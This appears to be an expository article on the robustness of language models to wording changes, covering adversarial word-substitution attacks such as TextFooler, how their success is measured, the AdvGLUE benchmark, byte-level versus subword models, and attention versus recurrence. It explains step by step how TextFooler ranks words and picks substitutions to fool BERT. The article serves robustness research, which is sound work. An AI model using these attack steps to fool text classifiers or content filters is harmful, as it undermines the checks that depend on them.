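# Architecture and built-in linguistic bias as a route to robust language understanding: attention, syntax and semantic similarity

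## What robustness to perturbation means and how it is measured

A language model is robust if its answer stays right when the wording of a text changes but the meaning does not. A program that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable should give the same result for "a gripping film" and "a gripping movie", and a typing error should not make it classify a favourable review as unfavourable. Many models that score well on ordinary test sets do badly when the wording changes in these ways. Developers can respond with more training data, larger models, training on altered texts, or a different network design. The effect of design is hard to judge because new designs usually arrive together with more data and more parameters, and because common tests do not all measure the same thing.

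### From text to answer

Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which in most models are whole words or common fragments of words. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of several hundred numbers that training has adjusted so that tokens with similar uses tend to have similar lists. Each embedding is a vector, and the usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. After the lookup, successive layers mix information between tokens, and a last layer turns the result into an answer.

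Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict missing or following words in a very large body of text, without human labels. In fine-tuning, it trains further on labelled examples of one task. Most of the experiments below attack BERT, a 2018 model whose base version has 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Two tasks recur in this research. In sentiment classification, the model classifies a text as favourable or unfavourable. Texts average 20 words in the MR collection of film-review sentences and 215 in the IMDB collection of whole reviews. In natural language inference (NLI), the model labels the second of two sentences as following from the first (entailment), conflicting with it (contradiction) or doing neither (neutral). For example, "a kid with red hat is running" entails that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running.

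A network's architecture is the fixed design that determines what input it takes, how its parts exchange information and how it produces an answer. A convolutional network processes short windows of neighbouring words. An LSTM processes one word after another and updates a memory as it goes. A transformer such as BERT uses attention, which lets every token draw information directly from every other token. Architecture matters for robustness because training data never fully determine which rule a model should learn. If every favourable review in the training set contains "great", a rule based only on that word fits the data as well as one based on the whole sentence. A model's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that favours one such rule over another, and part of it comes from the architecture.

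### Which changes should matter

A perturbation is a change to an input text. Character-level perturbations are typos or look-alike symbols, as in "fo0lish". Word-level perturbations are usually substitutions, such as "wind" for "breeze". Sentence-level perturbations are paraphrases, reorderings or added remarks.

Whether a perturbation preserves or changes meaning matters more than which of these levels it affects. A good model must keep its answer when the meaning is preserved, because the correct answer is the same, and change it when an edit alters the correct answer, even if that edit is a single "not". Robustness to meaning-preserving edits is worthless without sensitivity to meaning-changing ones, since a model could become perfectly stable by ignoring more of its input.

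Whether a change alters the right answer depends on the task. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would rarely change the sentiment of a film review, but it turns the entailment above into a neutral pair. Even a change that preserves meaning can alter the right answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" when the task is to tell Early Modern English from modern English.

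An adversarial attack searches for a perturbation that makes the model wrong. *Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) separates targeted attacks, which search against the model under test, from static ones, which reuse texts that fooled other models. It also distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the model's parameters, from black-box attackers, who can only submit texts and look at the outputs.

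### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a targeted black-box attack that substitutes words. It has become a standard test of robustness. The attack needs the model's confidence scores as well as its answers.

The attack begins by ranking the words of the text by importance. It deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text and records how far the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. With F(X) for the confidence in the correct answer on text X, the importance of a word w is

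F(X) − F(X without w).

If deleting a word is enough to change the model's answer, the word's score also includes the rise in the model's confidence in the wrong answer. TextFooler leaves function words such as "the" out of the ranking because changing them would break the sentence's grammar.

Then it takes the most important word and finds up to 50 candidate replacements whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word's vector. (Morris and colleagues give the cut-off as 0.5.) The vectors come from a set adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A tagger removes candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.

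TextFooler substitutes each surviving candidate into the sentence and uses a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole passage into one vector, to compare the new version with the original. It discards candidates whose similarity falls below a preset threshold and submits the remaining versions to the model. If any of them changes the model's answer, the attack keeps the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitution that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

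One sentence from the MR reviews reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed an LSTM's classification of the sentence.

Jin and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 test texts from each collection. On MR, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 2.8% for a convolutional network, from 80.7% to 3.1% for an LSTM and from 86.0% to 11.5% for BERT. BERT's accuracy fell further on SNLI, a set of NLI pairs drawn from image captions, from 89.4% to 4.0%. The attack on BERT changed about 17% of the words in an MR review and submitted about 166 versions of it. Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words in MR but picked them at random, BERT still got 68.3% right.

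Texts altered to fool one model often don't fool another. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered until an LSTM misclassified them. A test on a fixed set of altered texts can therefore make a model look far more robust than an attack targeted at that model would.

### Three numbers that can disagree

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model answers correctly. Attack success rate is the share of those correct answers that the attack turns wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still answers correctly under attack. For a targeted attack the three are tied together:

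robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

BERT's fall from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR is thus a success rate of 86.6%.

Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 test texts right and the attack turns 45 of them wrong. The success rate is 50% and the robust accuracy is 45%. Model B gets 80 right and loses 36, for a success rate of 45% and a robust accuracy of 44%. B is the more robust model by success rate, even though A has the higher robust accuracy. The measures disagree because A's extra correct answers included many fragile ones. Losing them raises the attack's success rate against A, but B had those texts wrong before the attack, so they don't count towards its success rate.

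A model that ignores its input can still score well on both measures. Suppose a third model labels every text "favourable", and half the texts are favourable. No attack can change its output, so the attack success rate is 0% and its robust accuracy is 50%, both better than the results for A and B. Only its clean accuracy, or a test with edits that change the meaning, would reveal the problem.

Papers also report how many words an attack had to change and how many queries it needed, since a model that fails only after heavy editing is somewhat robust. Accuracy on a static collection cannot be compared with robust accuracy under a targeted attack, because the collection contains only texts that have already caused errors in some other model.

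### Was the meaning really preserved?

All these measurements are valid only if the perturbed text should keep its original label. If the attack has changed the meaning, the model's new answer may be correct. Morris and colleagues list four conditions that an attack may have to meet, depending on its purpose: it keeps the meaning, adds no grammatical errors, stays close to the original spelling, and does not look tampered with. The first condition determines whether a changed answer counts as an error, and attackers check it automatically with the word-vector and sentence-encoder thresholds described above.

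Neither check measures meaning directly. Ordinary word vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) explains that "hot" and "cold" therefore lie close together, since they occur in the same contexts. TextFooler uses adjusted vectors for this reason. Some attacks set a maximum distance between word vectors instead of a minimum cosine. For vectors of length 1, the two tests are equivalent because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so a minimum cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a maximum distance of about 0.45.

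Human judgement is the standard behind both, and it depends on the question asked. Jin and colleagues had two judges per task rate altered sentences as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the originals, and got an average of 0.91 out of 1 on MR. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those of an earlier attack that uses a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. People readily call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, which probably explains much of the gap. In one altered review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

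Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity thresholds that people would accept. They had judges rate pairs of words and chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9. Keeping that fixed, they generated texts at sentence similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where judges on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. They added a grammar checker and attacked BERT again without changing TextFooler's search method.

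| Test set | Meaning preserved (1–5), original thresholds | Meaning preserved, strict thresholds | Success rate, original | Success rate, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (review sentences) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (inference) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI (inference) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

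The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in the success rate. Removing it raised the rate on MR to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% for removing the sentence threshold and only 11.6% for removing the grammar checker.

BERT may be less robust than the 5% to 15% success rate left after strict filtering suggests. The filter also rejects legitimate synonyms, so this rate reflects one search of a small space, and a better search or a full paraphrase might find more failures. Some of the remaining failures are clearly the model's fault. For example, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" flipped BERT's classification of one review. But most of the original success rate disappeared once the texts had to satisfy human readers, and a 90% success rate from a loosely constrained attack is weak evidence of how often a model misreads a fair rewording.

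The same work shows how thresholds can distort comparisons. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than the genetic attack's because it allowed worse substitutions, not because its search method was better. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, the genetic one succeeded more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under loose thresholds and 12.0% against 10.6% under strict ones.

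Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the problem to the replacement words these attacks draw on. They examined 26,600 words that an attack called PWWS had replaced using WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms by sense. Only 20.2% of the replacements fitted the sense of the original word. Another 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". The neighbour lists that TextFooler uses were less accurate. Of 30 proposed words, on average 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense, 1.55 were other forms of the same word and the remaining 27 or so were none of these. WordNet is a strict test, and Chiang and Lee did not have people rate the remaining words, so some may have been acceptable in context.

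Chiang and Lee found the filters no better. Word-vector similarity filtered out antonyms almost perfectly, but it barely separated synonyms of the right sense from synonyms of the wrong sense, and it rated inflected forms of a word above its true synonyms. Sentence-encoder similarity hardly changed when individual words did. Replacing words with random common ones left the average similarity above roughly 0.80, while attacks typically set the minimum at 0.85 or lower, and antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. The strict attack is affected too, because a higher word-similarity threshold favours changes of inflection. The "films" example is one such change. The grammar checker often misses them: when Chiang and Lee corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs per text, it flagged an average of 0.97 errors.

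Newer encoders still have this weakness. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested embedding models with controlled edits and found that antonyms (31%) and negation (29%) were much more frequent sources of confusion than replacing a word with a more general one (about 9%). *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found that some models could not distinguish an insertion that preserves the meaning from one that negates it. A similarity threshold also does not transfer from one encoder to another, because the typical spread of similarities differs between them, so *CDAE* (2026) supplemented raw cosines with a ranking test. Morris and colleagues' threshold of 0.98 is specific to the BERT-based encoder they used, and TextFooler used a different one.

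Newer attacks can also change a text's meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a word-substitution attack that did well on automatic scores. Human judges found that 7% of its sampled texts kept the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The sample came from one dataset and almost entirely from attacks on one hardened model, where only drastic edits may have worked. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to check whether five recent attacks on BERT had succeeded by altering the meaning. GPT-4o correctly classified 91.5% of the original film reviews but between 61% and 66% of the altered ones. For news items, it correctly classified 89.4% of the originals and between 73% and 87% of the altered texts. A language model is a convenient judge, but an altered text can mislead it too. Using one also doesn't remove the old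 trade-off between preserving meaning and attacking successfully. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a model scores similarity from 1 to 10, and raising the minimum score keeps texts closer to the original but makes the attack harder to complete.

Researchers still use the old attacks. *RTD-Guard* (2026) tests its defence on TextFooler, PWWS and the strict version by Morris and colleagues, among others. This would matter less for comparing architectures if invalid texts lowered every model's score equally, but they may not. One MR review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". BERT's prediction changed from unfavourable to favourable. Many readers would also judge the altered review favourable, yet a model that missed the change would have scored as more robust.

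### AdvGLUE: a filtered, fixed test

One way to deal with doubtful texts is to have people check them once and then test every model on the same set. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known set of this kind, AdvGLUE, built from a standard suite of language-understanding tasks called GLUE. AdvGLUE covers five of the GLUE tasks: sentiment (SST-2), detecting duplicate questions (QQP), and three forms of inference (MNLI, QNLI and RTE).

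Wang and colleagues gathered perturbations from 14 methods, including TextFooler, a typo generator, paraphrase by syntactic template, the addition of irrelevant web addresses, and examples people wrote to fool models. They ran the automatic attacks against BERT, RoBERTa (a BERT with improved pretraining) and an ensemble of RoBERTas, and kept an example made against one model only if it also fooled the other two. They removed word-level examples that changed more than 15% of the words, and kept only the sentence-level examples most similar to the original. Five annotators then labelled each remaining example. To qualify, annotators had to label 85% of a practice batch correctly. The researchers kept an example only if at least four annotators agreed on a label and that label matched the original. Examples written by people, and those that merely add distractions, did not go through this filtering.

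About 90% of the automatically generated examples were rejected. Wang and colleagues summarize this as 90% changing the meaning or misleading annotators, but their own breakdown supports a weaker claim. Automatic filtering removed 60% to 80% of the examples because they fooled too few models or changed too many words, and failure to fool RoBERTa doesn't show whether an example's meaning changed. Of the examples that reached human annotators, 30% to 40% were rejected because the annotators didn't agree enough and 20% to 30% because the agreed label had changed, so at least half failed at this stage.

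The hidden test set has 4,978 examples: 1,864 for MNLI, 1,420 for SST-2, 968 for QNLI, 422 for QQP and 304 for RTE. A further tenth of the material is publicly available for development. These sets are small. For a model that scores 60% on RTE, the margin of sampling error is five or six points either way, which is larger than many of the differences that papers report.

The models Wang and colleagues tested scored far lower on AdvGLUE than on GLUE. The large version of BERT averaged 33.7 on AdvGLUE against 85.8 on GLUE, RoBERTa 50.2 against 91.4, and DeBERTa, a transformer with a modified form of attention, 60.9 against 92.7. These scores don't reliably rank architectures, because the automatic examples were chosen for being ones BERT and RoBERTa got wrong, which counts against close relatives of those two models. On SST-2, where guessing would give about 50%, BERT scored 33%, as one would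 expect on a test made from the mistakes of closely related models. Wang and colleagues reply that the examples transfer widely, and point to ELECTRA, a differently pretrained transformer that was not among the models attacked and still averaged only 41.7, below RoBERTa. That result shows the test is also hard for models that were not attacked, but not that it is equally hard for all models.

### What a comparison of architectures must hold equal

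In Jin and colleagues' results, BERT's accuracy on MR under attack was 11.5% and the LSTM's was 3.1%. Attention might explain this gap of about eight points, but so might model size, pretraining or clean accuracy. BERT had 110 million parameters and was pretrained as a whole network, while the LSTM had a single layer with 150 hidden units, and only its word vectors were pretrained. BERT was also more accurate before the attack, and Jin and colleagues observe that more accurate models are generally harder to attack.

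The models must therefore have the same pretraining and fine-tuning data and similar numbers of parameters. Their clean accuracy should match, or at least be reported alongside both robustness measures, so that readers can see whether those measures conflict, as they did for A and B. The attack must be equally strong against each model, with the same search method, query limit, thresholds and encoder, and a fresh search for each one. Even then, an unusual design may look more robust than it is if the standard attack happens to work poorly on it. For this reason, some researchers build adaptive attacks using knowledge of the defence, and others look for certified robustness, a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the answer.

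Robustness comparisons also need repeated training runs. Jin and colleagues reported that training BERT on TextFooler's output raised its robust accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues trained five models per dataset from different random starting points, saw large variation between them, and found no significant gain. They suspect that the earlier result came from a single run. If two architectures are each trained only once, a lead of a few points for one of them may also reflect this variation.

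Sourati and colleagues come close to the right design because the two models they compare differ mainly in the final stage. Both use the same pretrained network with the same layers frozen, but one ends in a standard classifier and the other in a prototype classifier, which decides by distance to learned typical examples. When the network was BART and the task was sorting AG News items by topic, the prototype classifier cut TextFooler's success rate from 76.5% to 62.2%. It also raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.8% on a static set of TextFooler examples made against other models.

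## Reading characters or bytes instead of word pieces

A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens from a set that is usually fixed before training, and passes the network only a number for each token. The network therefore has no direct access to the letters inside a token, and two spellings that differ by one letter can reach it as unrelated inputs. Models that take in characters or bytes avoid this problem, but their sequences are much longer.

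### How one typo breaks up a word

The usual way to build a vocabulary of word pieces is byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which is about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Common words end up as single tokens and rare ones as several. To process new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them.

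Suppose a toy tokenizer has learned five merges, in this order: o+r, d+o, c+t, ct+or, do+ctor. Applied to "doctor", they yield the single token "doctor". In the misspelling "doctro", o is never followed by r, so only d+o and c+t apply, leaving four tokens: "do", "ct", "r" and "o". The typo changed two of six bytes, but the two spellings have no tokens in common. The network learned its vector for "doctor" from sentences about doctors, while it learned its vectors for "ct" and "r" from whatever words the tokenizer split into those fragments. Later layers must reconstruct the word from the four tokens.

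The text used to build the vocabulary also affects how badly a typo breaks up a word. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out that a tokenizer built from web pages full of the typo "teh" is more likely to have a token for it than one built from carefully edited text.

### From character convolutions to learned chunks

An early alternative keeps the word as the unit but computes its vector from its letters. A character convolution slides a filter along the word, calculates several numbers for each window of, say, three letters, and keeps the largest value of each number across the windows. "Doctor" has the windows doc, oct, cto and tor. The typo "doctro" has doc, oct, ctr and tro, so two of the four windows stay the same. The rest of the network still processes one vector per word, so the sequence does not grow, but computing a vector takes more computation than looking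 one up. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) note in *Byte Latent Transformer* that a BERT variant built this way improved results on medical text but needed much more computation.

ByT5, published in 2022, reads bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. A plain English letter is one byte and a Chinese character is usually three. A typical word piece covers about four bytes, and ByT5 does not shorten the sequence, so each layer processes about four times as many positions as it would with word pieces, and full attention makes about sixteen times as many comparisons between positions. More efficient attention would not eliminate the extra computation, because in large models most of the computation happens in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

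CANINE, another 2022 model, reads characters and shortens the sequence at a fixed rate. Local attention first mixes neighbouring characters, a convolution then keeps one vector for every few of them, and a deep transformer processes the shorter sequence. Fixed groups handle noisy text poorly because one missing letter shifts every later group by one character. The same word can also be grouped differently in different sentences.

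The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) instead starts a new group, called a patch, where the text becomes hard to predict. A separate byte-level language model of 100 million parameters gives each possible next byte a probability p, and the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

is high when many continuations are plausible. A patch begins wherever H exceeds a threshold. In "George R.R. Martin", the G is a patch by itself and everything from the first e onwards is another, because the rest of the name is easy to predict. A small encoder compresses each patch into one vector, a large transformer processes these vectors, and a small decoder turns its output back into bytes. Patches of 4.5 bytes on average make BLT about as expensive to run as a subword model, and patches of eight bytes would save nearly half of that computation. A typo is not a purely local event in BLT either. The encoder adds a vector for every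 run of three to eight bytes, so one altered byte in the middle of a text changes 33 of these lookups.

H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, introduced, has no separate model for placing boundaries. Its encoder produces a vector for each byte, and two learned projections turn that vector into q and k. The score for a boundary before byte t is

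p = ½ × (1 − cos(q at t, k at t−1)),

and H-Net starts a new chunk where p is at least 0.5, which means where the cosine is zero or negative. Only the vectors at boundaries go on to the main network. An extra term in training keeps the share of boundaries near a target, since H-Net could otherwise keep nearly every byte or discard too many. A two-stage version applies the same procedure again to the chunks and ends with about seven bytes per chunk. Even when the spaces are missing, H-Net often still places boundaries between words.

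Grouping bytes recovers only part of the lost speed. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, timed 24-layer models and found that the subword version trained 3.2 times as fast as the pure byte version and ran 3.6 times as fast. Models that processed whole words in 18 layers trained twice as fast as the pure byte version and ran 1.9 times as fast. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, found that ungrouped byte transformers predicted text better than subword transformers with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword transformers trained with the same amount of computation.

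Developers can also convert a trained subword model into one that reads bytes. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) turned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 into an H-Net, using about 125 billion bytes of training text. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 56.0 to 51.8.

### The 2018 spelling test

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of whether character input helps against typos. They took sentence pairs from MultiNLI, picked a random word in the second sentence, and either swapped two neighbouring letters or replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. None of the six models they tested was a transformer.

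| Model | Relevant design | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | stacked LSTMs over word vectors | 74.2% | 51.1% |
| InferSent | LSTM over word vectors, max pooling | 70.3% | 58.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | stacked LSTMs, character convolutions, ensemble | 73.7% | 68.3% |
| RiverCorners | LSTM over word vectors, mean pooling | 71.3% | 66.6% |
| LSTM baseline | LSTM over word vectors, mean pooling | 70.2% | 65.0% |
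| Bag of words | sum of word vectors, no word order | 63.5% | 60.3% |

The most accurate model lost 23 points and InferSent lost 12, while the others lost between three and just over five. Naik and colleagues credit the character convolutions for the stability of Chen and colleagues' model. For the other three stable models, which start from ordinary word vectors, they point to averaging or summing. Mean pooling averages a sentence's word vectors, so in a ten-word sentence a change to one vector moves the average by only a tenth as much. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each coordinate, so one odd word can supply many of the values in the sentence vector.

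Both explanations are plausible, but the test cannot separate them from other differences between the models. Chen and colleagues' model also had gated attention and was an ensemble. It lost slightly more than the two mean-pooling models, which had no character input. The least accurate model had the smallest loss. Averaging also dilutes edits that should change the answer. When Naik and colleagues replaced a word with its antonym, which should usually produce a contradiction, the bag-of-words model was right 6.3% of the time, far below the 33% expected from guessing.

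### Comparisons with matched training data

Newer experiments train a byte model and a subword model on the same text with similar amounts of computation. Pagnoni and colleagues trained BLT and a Llama 3 model, each with 8 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens. Hwang and colleagues trained a two-stage H-Net with 1.6 billion parameters and a transformer with 1.3 billion, which used GPT-2's tokenizer, on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Both teams tested their models on HellaSwag, where the model picks the right continuation of a passage from four options, so guessing gives 25%. They added five kinds of noise to the texts. Among them, "spaced capitals" capitalizes every letter and puts spaces between the characters, "dropped letters" removes 10% of the characters, and "repeated letters" repeats 20% of them up to four times.

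| HellaSwag accuracy (%) | Llama 3, 8B | BLT, 8B | Transformer, 1.3B | H-Net, 1.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 79.1 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| Spaced capitals | 45.6 | 57.9 | 31.6 | 31.1 |
| Dropped letters | 53.8 | 58.2 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 28.0 | 44.1 |
| Repeated letters | 57.0 | 66.6 | 28.5 | 33.0 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 43.0 | 61.7 |

BLT outscores Llama 3 on every kind of noise. It is only 1.5 points ahead on clean text, so most of its lead under noise reflects better tolerance of noise. Pagnoni and colleagues report an average of 64.3 for BLT under noise, but the five scores average 65.1, which fits the eight-point advantage they describe over Llama 3's 56.9.

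H-Net's average lead of 8.6 points comes mostly from random capitals and all capitals. On the other three kinds of noise it leads by an average of 2.7 points, less than its 4.2-point lead on clean text. The lead on capitals is probably larger because a byte model has only 26 pairs of upper- and lower-case letters to relate, each very common in training, whereas a subword model must relate "doctor" to whatever pieces "dOCtoR" produces. H-Net still has some advantage on damaged spelling. With dropped letters, it kept 26% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 17% for the transformer.

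That way of counting can make a weak model look robust. Hwang and colleagues report a "robustness score" that matches, within rounding, the share of above-chance accuracy left after noise. In a smaller set of models matched for computation, a pure byte transformer scored 36.9 and the subword transformer 20.2, though their average accuracies under noise were almost the same, at 30.7% and 30.9%. The byte model scored higher because it was less accurate on clean text, at 40.5% against 54.5%. At least at this size, better noise tolerance for the same computation came from grouping bytes well.

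*TokSuite* covers more tokenizers, using 14 models of about one billion parameters that differ only in their tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues tested them on about 5,000 questions, many with errors and spelling variants that native speakers of five languages had written. The model with ByT5's byte vocabulary was substantially more robust than those with standard subword tokenizers. It had also processed less text, about 100 gigabytes compared with 471 for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer, because every model trained on the same number of tokens. Byte input is not the only way to improve robustness, since a second unusually robust model used TokenMonster, a tokenizer that still produces multi-character pieces but looks ahead and revises where it splits the text. None of the models performed well on unusual Unicode formatting or technical notation.

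Two smaller experiments help show where the benefit comes from. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) kept GPT-2's tokenizer but computed each token's embedding from its bytes and their positions. Typos lengthened the token sequence by the same 8% in both models, yet the model with byte-based embeddings did better on every overall measure of stability. The models had 124 million parameters, and the test covered 110 pairs of prompts and one training run. *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) ran the same trained model with finer and coarser tokens. Finer tokens made it more robust to typos, by 0.154 on the paper's measure. A model without the special components for switching between token sizes gained just as much (0.161), so training on several sizes was enough to produce the gain.

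Later byte-level models have not clearly widened the gap. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports averages of 29.00% for its model and 27.73% for a transformer across clean and noisy HellaSwag, both close to what guessing would score.

A model's skill at spelling is a poor guide to how well it handles noisy text. On CUTE, which asks a model to spell words or swap letters in them, Edman and Fraser found that pure byte models beat every version that groups bytes into words, mainly because their attention works on single bytes. But on noisy text, Hwang and colleagues' grouped models beat the pure byte ones. BLT spelled words correctly 99.9% of the time and the matched Llama 3 only 1.1%, but their scores on noisy HellaSwag were much closer.

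### Noise the model has trained on

Hwang and colleagues added no artificial noise to the training text, so the models had not been deliberately trained on the corruption in the tests. Ordinary web pages do contain typos and capitals, though, so neither was wholly new to any of these models. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews earlier work in which training on noise also helped models without byte input. A Llama 3.1 model trained on sixteen times as much data as BLT nearly matched BLT's average score under noise.

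The extra data helped more with some kinds of noise than others. Pagnoni and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 scored 61.3% on spaced capitals, compared with 57.9% for BLT and 45.6% for the Llama 3 trained on as much data as BLT. On repeated letters it scored 61.5%, five points below BLT, and on the other three kinds of noise it came within a point of BLT. The comparison tests the effect of more training text, so it gives only a hint of what deliberate training on noise would do.

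Training a model on one perturbation may also fail to prepare it for another. Naik and colleagues trained their LSTM baseline on sentences ending in "and false is not true". Its accuracy on sentences with that ending rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, but its accuracy was 49.0% when the added phrase was "green is not red". These additions were whole phrases, though, and a byte model trained on dropped letters might adapt better to swapped letters, since both changes leave most of the word intact.

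### Typos are not synonyms

Words with similar meanings don't necessarily look alike as bytes. "Film" and "movie" have no letter in the same position, while "hot" is one byte away from "hat" and "not" is one byte away from "now". A model that treated all similar spellings alike would miss changes of meaning, so a byte model has to learn from context which small differences matter. Like a subword model, it also has to learn that "film" and "movie" are related, unless its designers add something like an encoding that merges synonyms.

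The noise tests of BLT and H-Net contain no synonyms or paraphrases, so the models' gains on them are not evidence of robustness to either. The closest evidence for byte models comes from a CUTE task that asks, for example, whether "seem" or "acre" is closer in meaning to "are". BLT scored 90.5% and the matched Llama 3 scored 65%, so BLT was not simply choosing the word with the more similar spelling. But Llama 3.1 scored 0% on the same task, which suggests the prompt format accounts for part of these differences.

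The 2018 results are evidence against the idea that robustness to misspellings generally carries over to other changes. Chen and colleagues' model, which uses character convolutions, lost 5.4 points to misspellings but 15.4 when Naik and colleagues appended "and true is true", a phrase that changes neither the meaning nor any of the original words. On antonyms, the model was right 11.6% of the time. It usually labelled a sentence and its near-opposite as an entailment because the two shared almost all their words.

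## How a changed word spreads through attention and through recurrence

Whether a model reads bytes or word pieces, it turns a text into vectors, and replacing a word changes the vectors at one or a few positions. How far the change spreads depends on how the network passes information between positions. Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* that attention limits this spread better than recurrence does, and supported the claim with a theorem and a series of attacks on LSTMs and transformers. The theorem is correct but covers only part of what happens in an attention layer, and later experiments gave conflicting results on whether a transformer without pretraining is more robust than an LSTM.

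### One attention head and one recurrent step

An attention head takes one vector per token, x₁ to xₙ, and multiplies each by three learned matrices. This gives every position a query qᵢ = Qxᵢ, a key kᵢ = Kxᵢ and a value vᵢ = Vxᵢ. The score sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ determines how much position i draws from position j. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head's output at position i is the weighted sum of the values:

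wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ.

In the sentence "I truly enjoyed my visit here", with one token per word, replacing "enjoyed" changes x₃ by some vector Δ. Of the six scores for "visit", only the one with the third word changes, by q₅ · KΔ. Each of the other four unchanged words also has one changed score. All six scores for the third word change, so 11 of the 36 scores in the head change.

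A simple recurrent network instead computes

zᵢ = σ(Axᵢ + Bzᵢ₋₁),

where A and B are learned matrices and σ is a squashing function such as tanh. A new x₃ changes z₃, which feeds into z₄, and so on to the end of the sentence. The states z₁ and z₂ stay the same. Many recurrent classifiers add a second network that reads from right to left, and in those every position changes.

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that an attacker can more easily influence all the vectors of a recurrent network. The count alone does not support this, because it compares scores in one network with states in the other and leaves out the size of the changes. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so after m steps the change is at most ‖B‖ᵐ times its initial size, where ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B can lengthen a vector. If ‖B‖ is 0.5, at most 1/32 of the change is left after five steps. If ‖B‖ is above 1, the change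 can grow. The theoretical comparison also uses this simple network, while the experiments used an LSTM. An LSTM multiplies its memory at each step by a forget gate between 0 and 1, so it can carry a change to the end of the text or erase it, depending on the gates.

### A bound on the change in scores

Theorem 1 of Hsieh and colleagues concerns the single score that changes for each unchanged word. It assumes that the vectors xᵢ have length 1 and point in uniformly random directions in d dimensions, and that Δ has length at most δ. Then

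expected size of the score change ≤ Cδ/√d,

where C = ‖Q‖‖K‖. The reason is that random directions in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so a fixed vector has a small inner product with most of them.

Suppose C = 1 and δ = 0.5, which for vectors of length 1 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875 between the old word and the new one. The bound is 0.0625 for d = 64 and about 0.018 for d = 768, the width of BERT-base. The theorem also implies that the probability of a score changing by 0.1 or more is at most 0.625 for d = 64 and 0.18 for d = 768.

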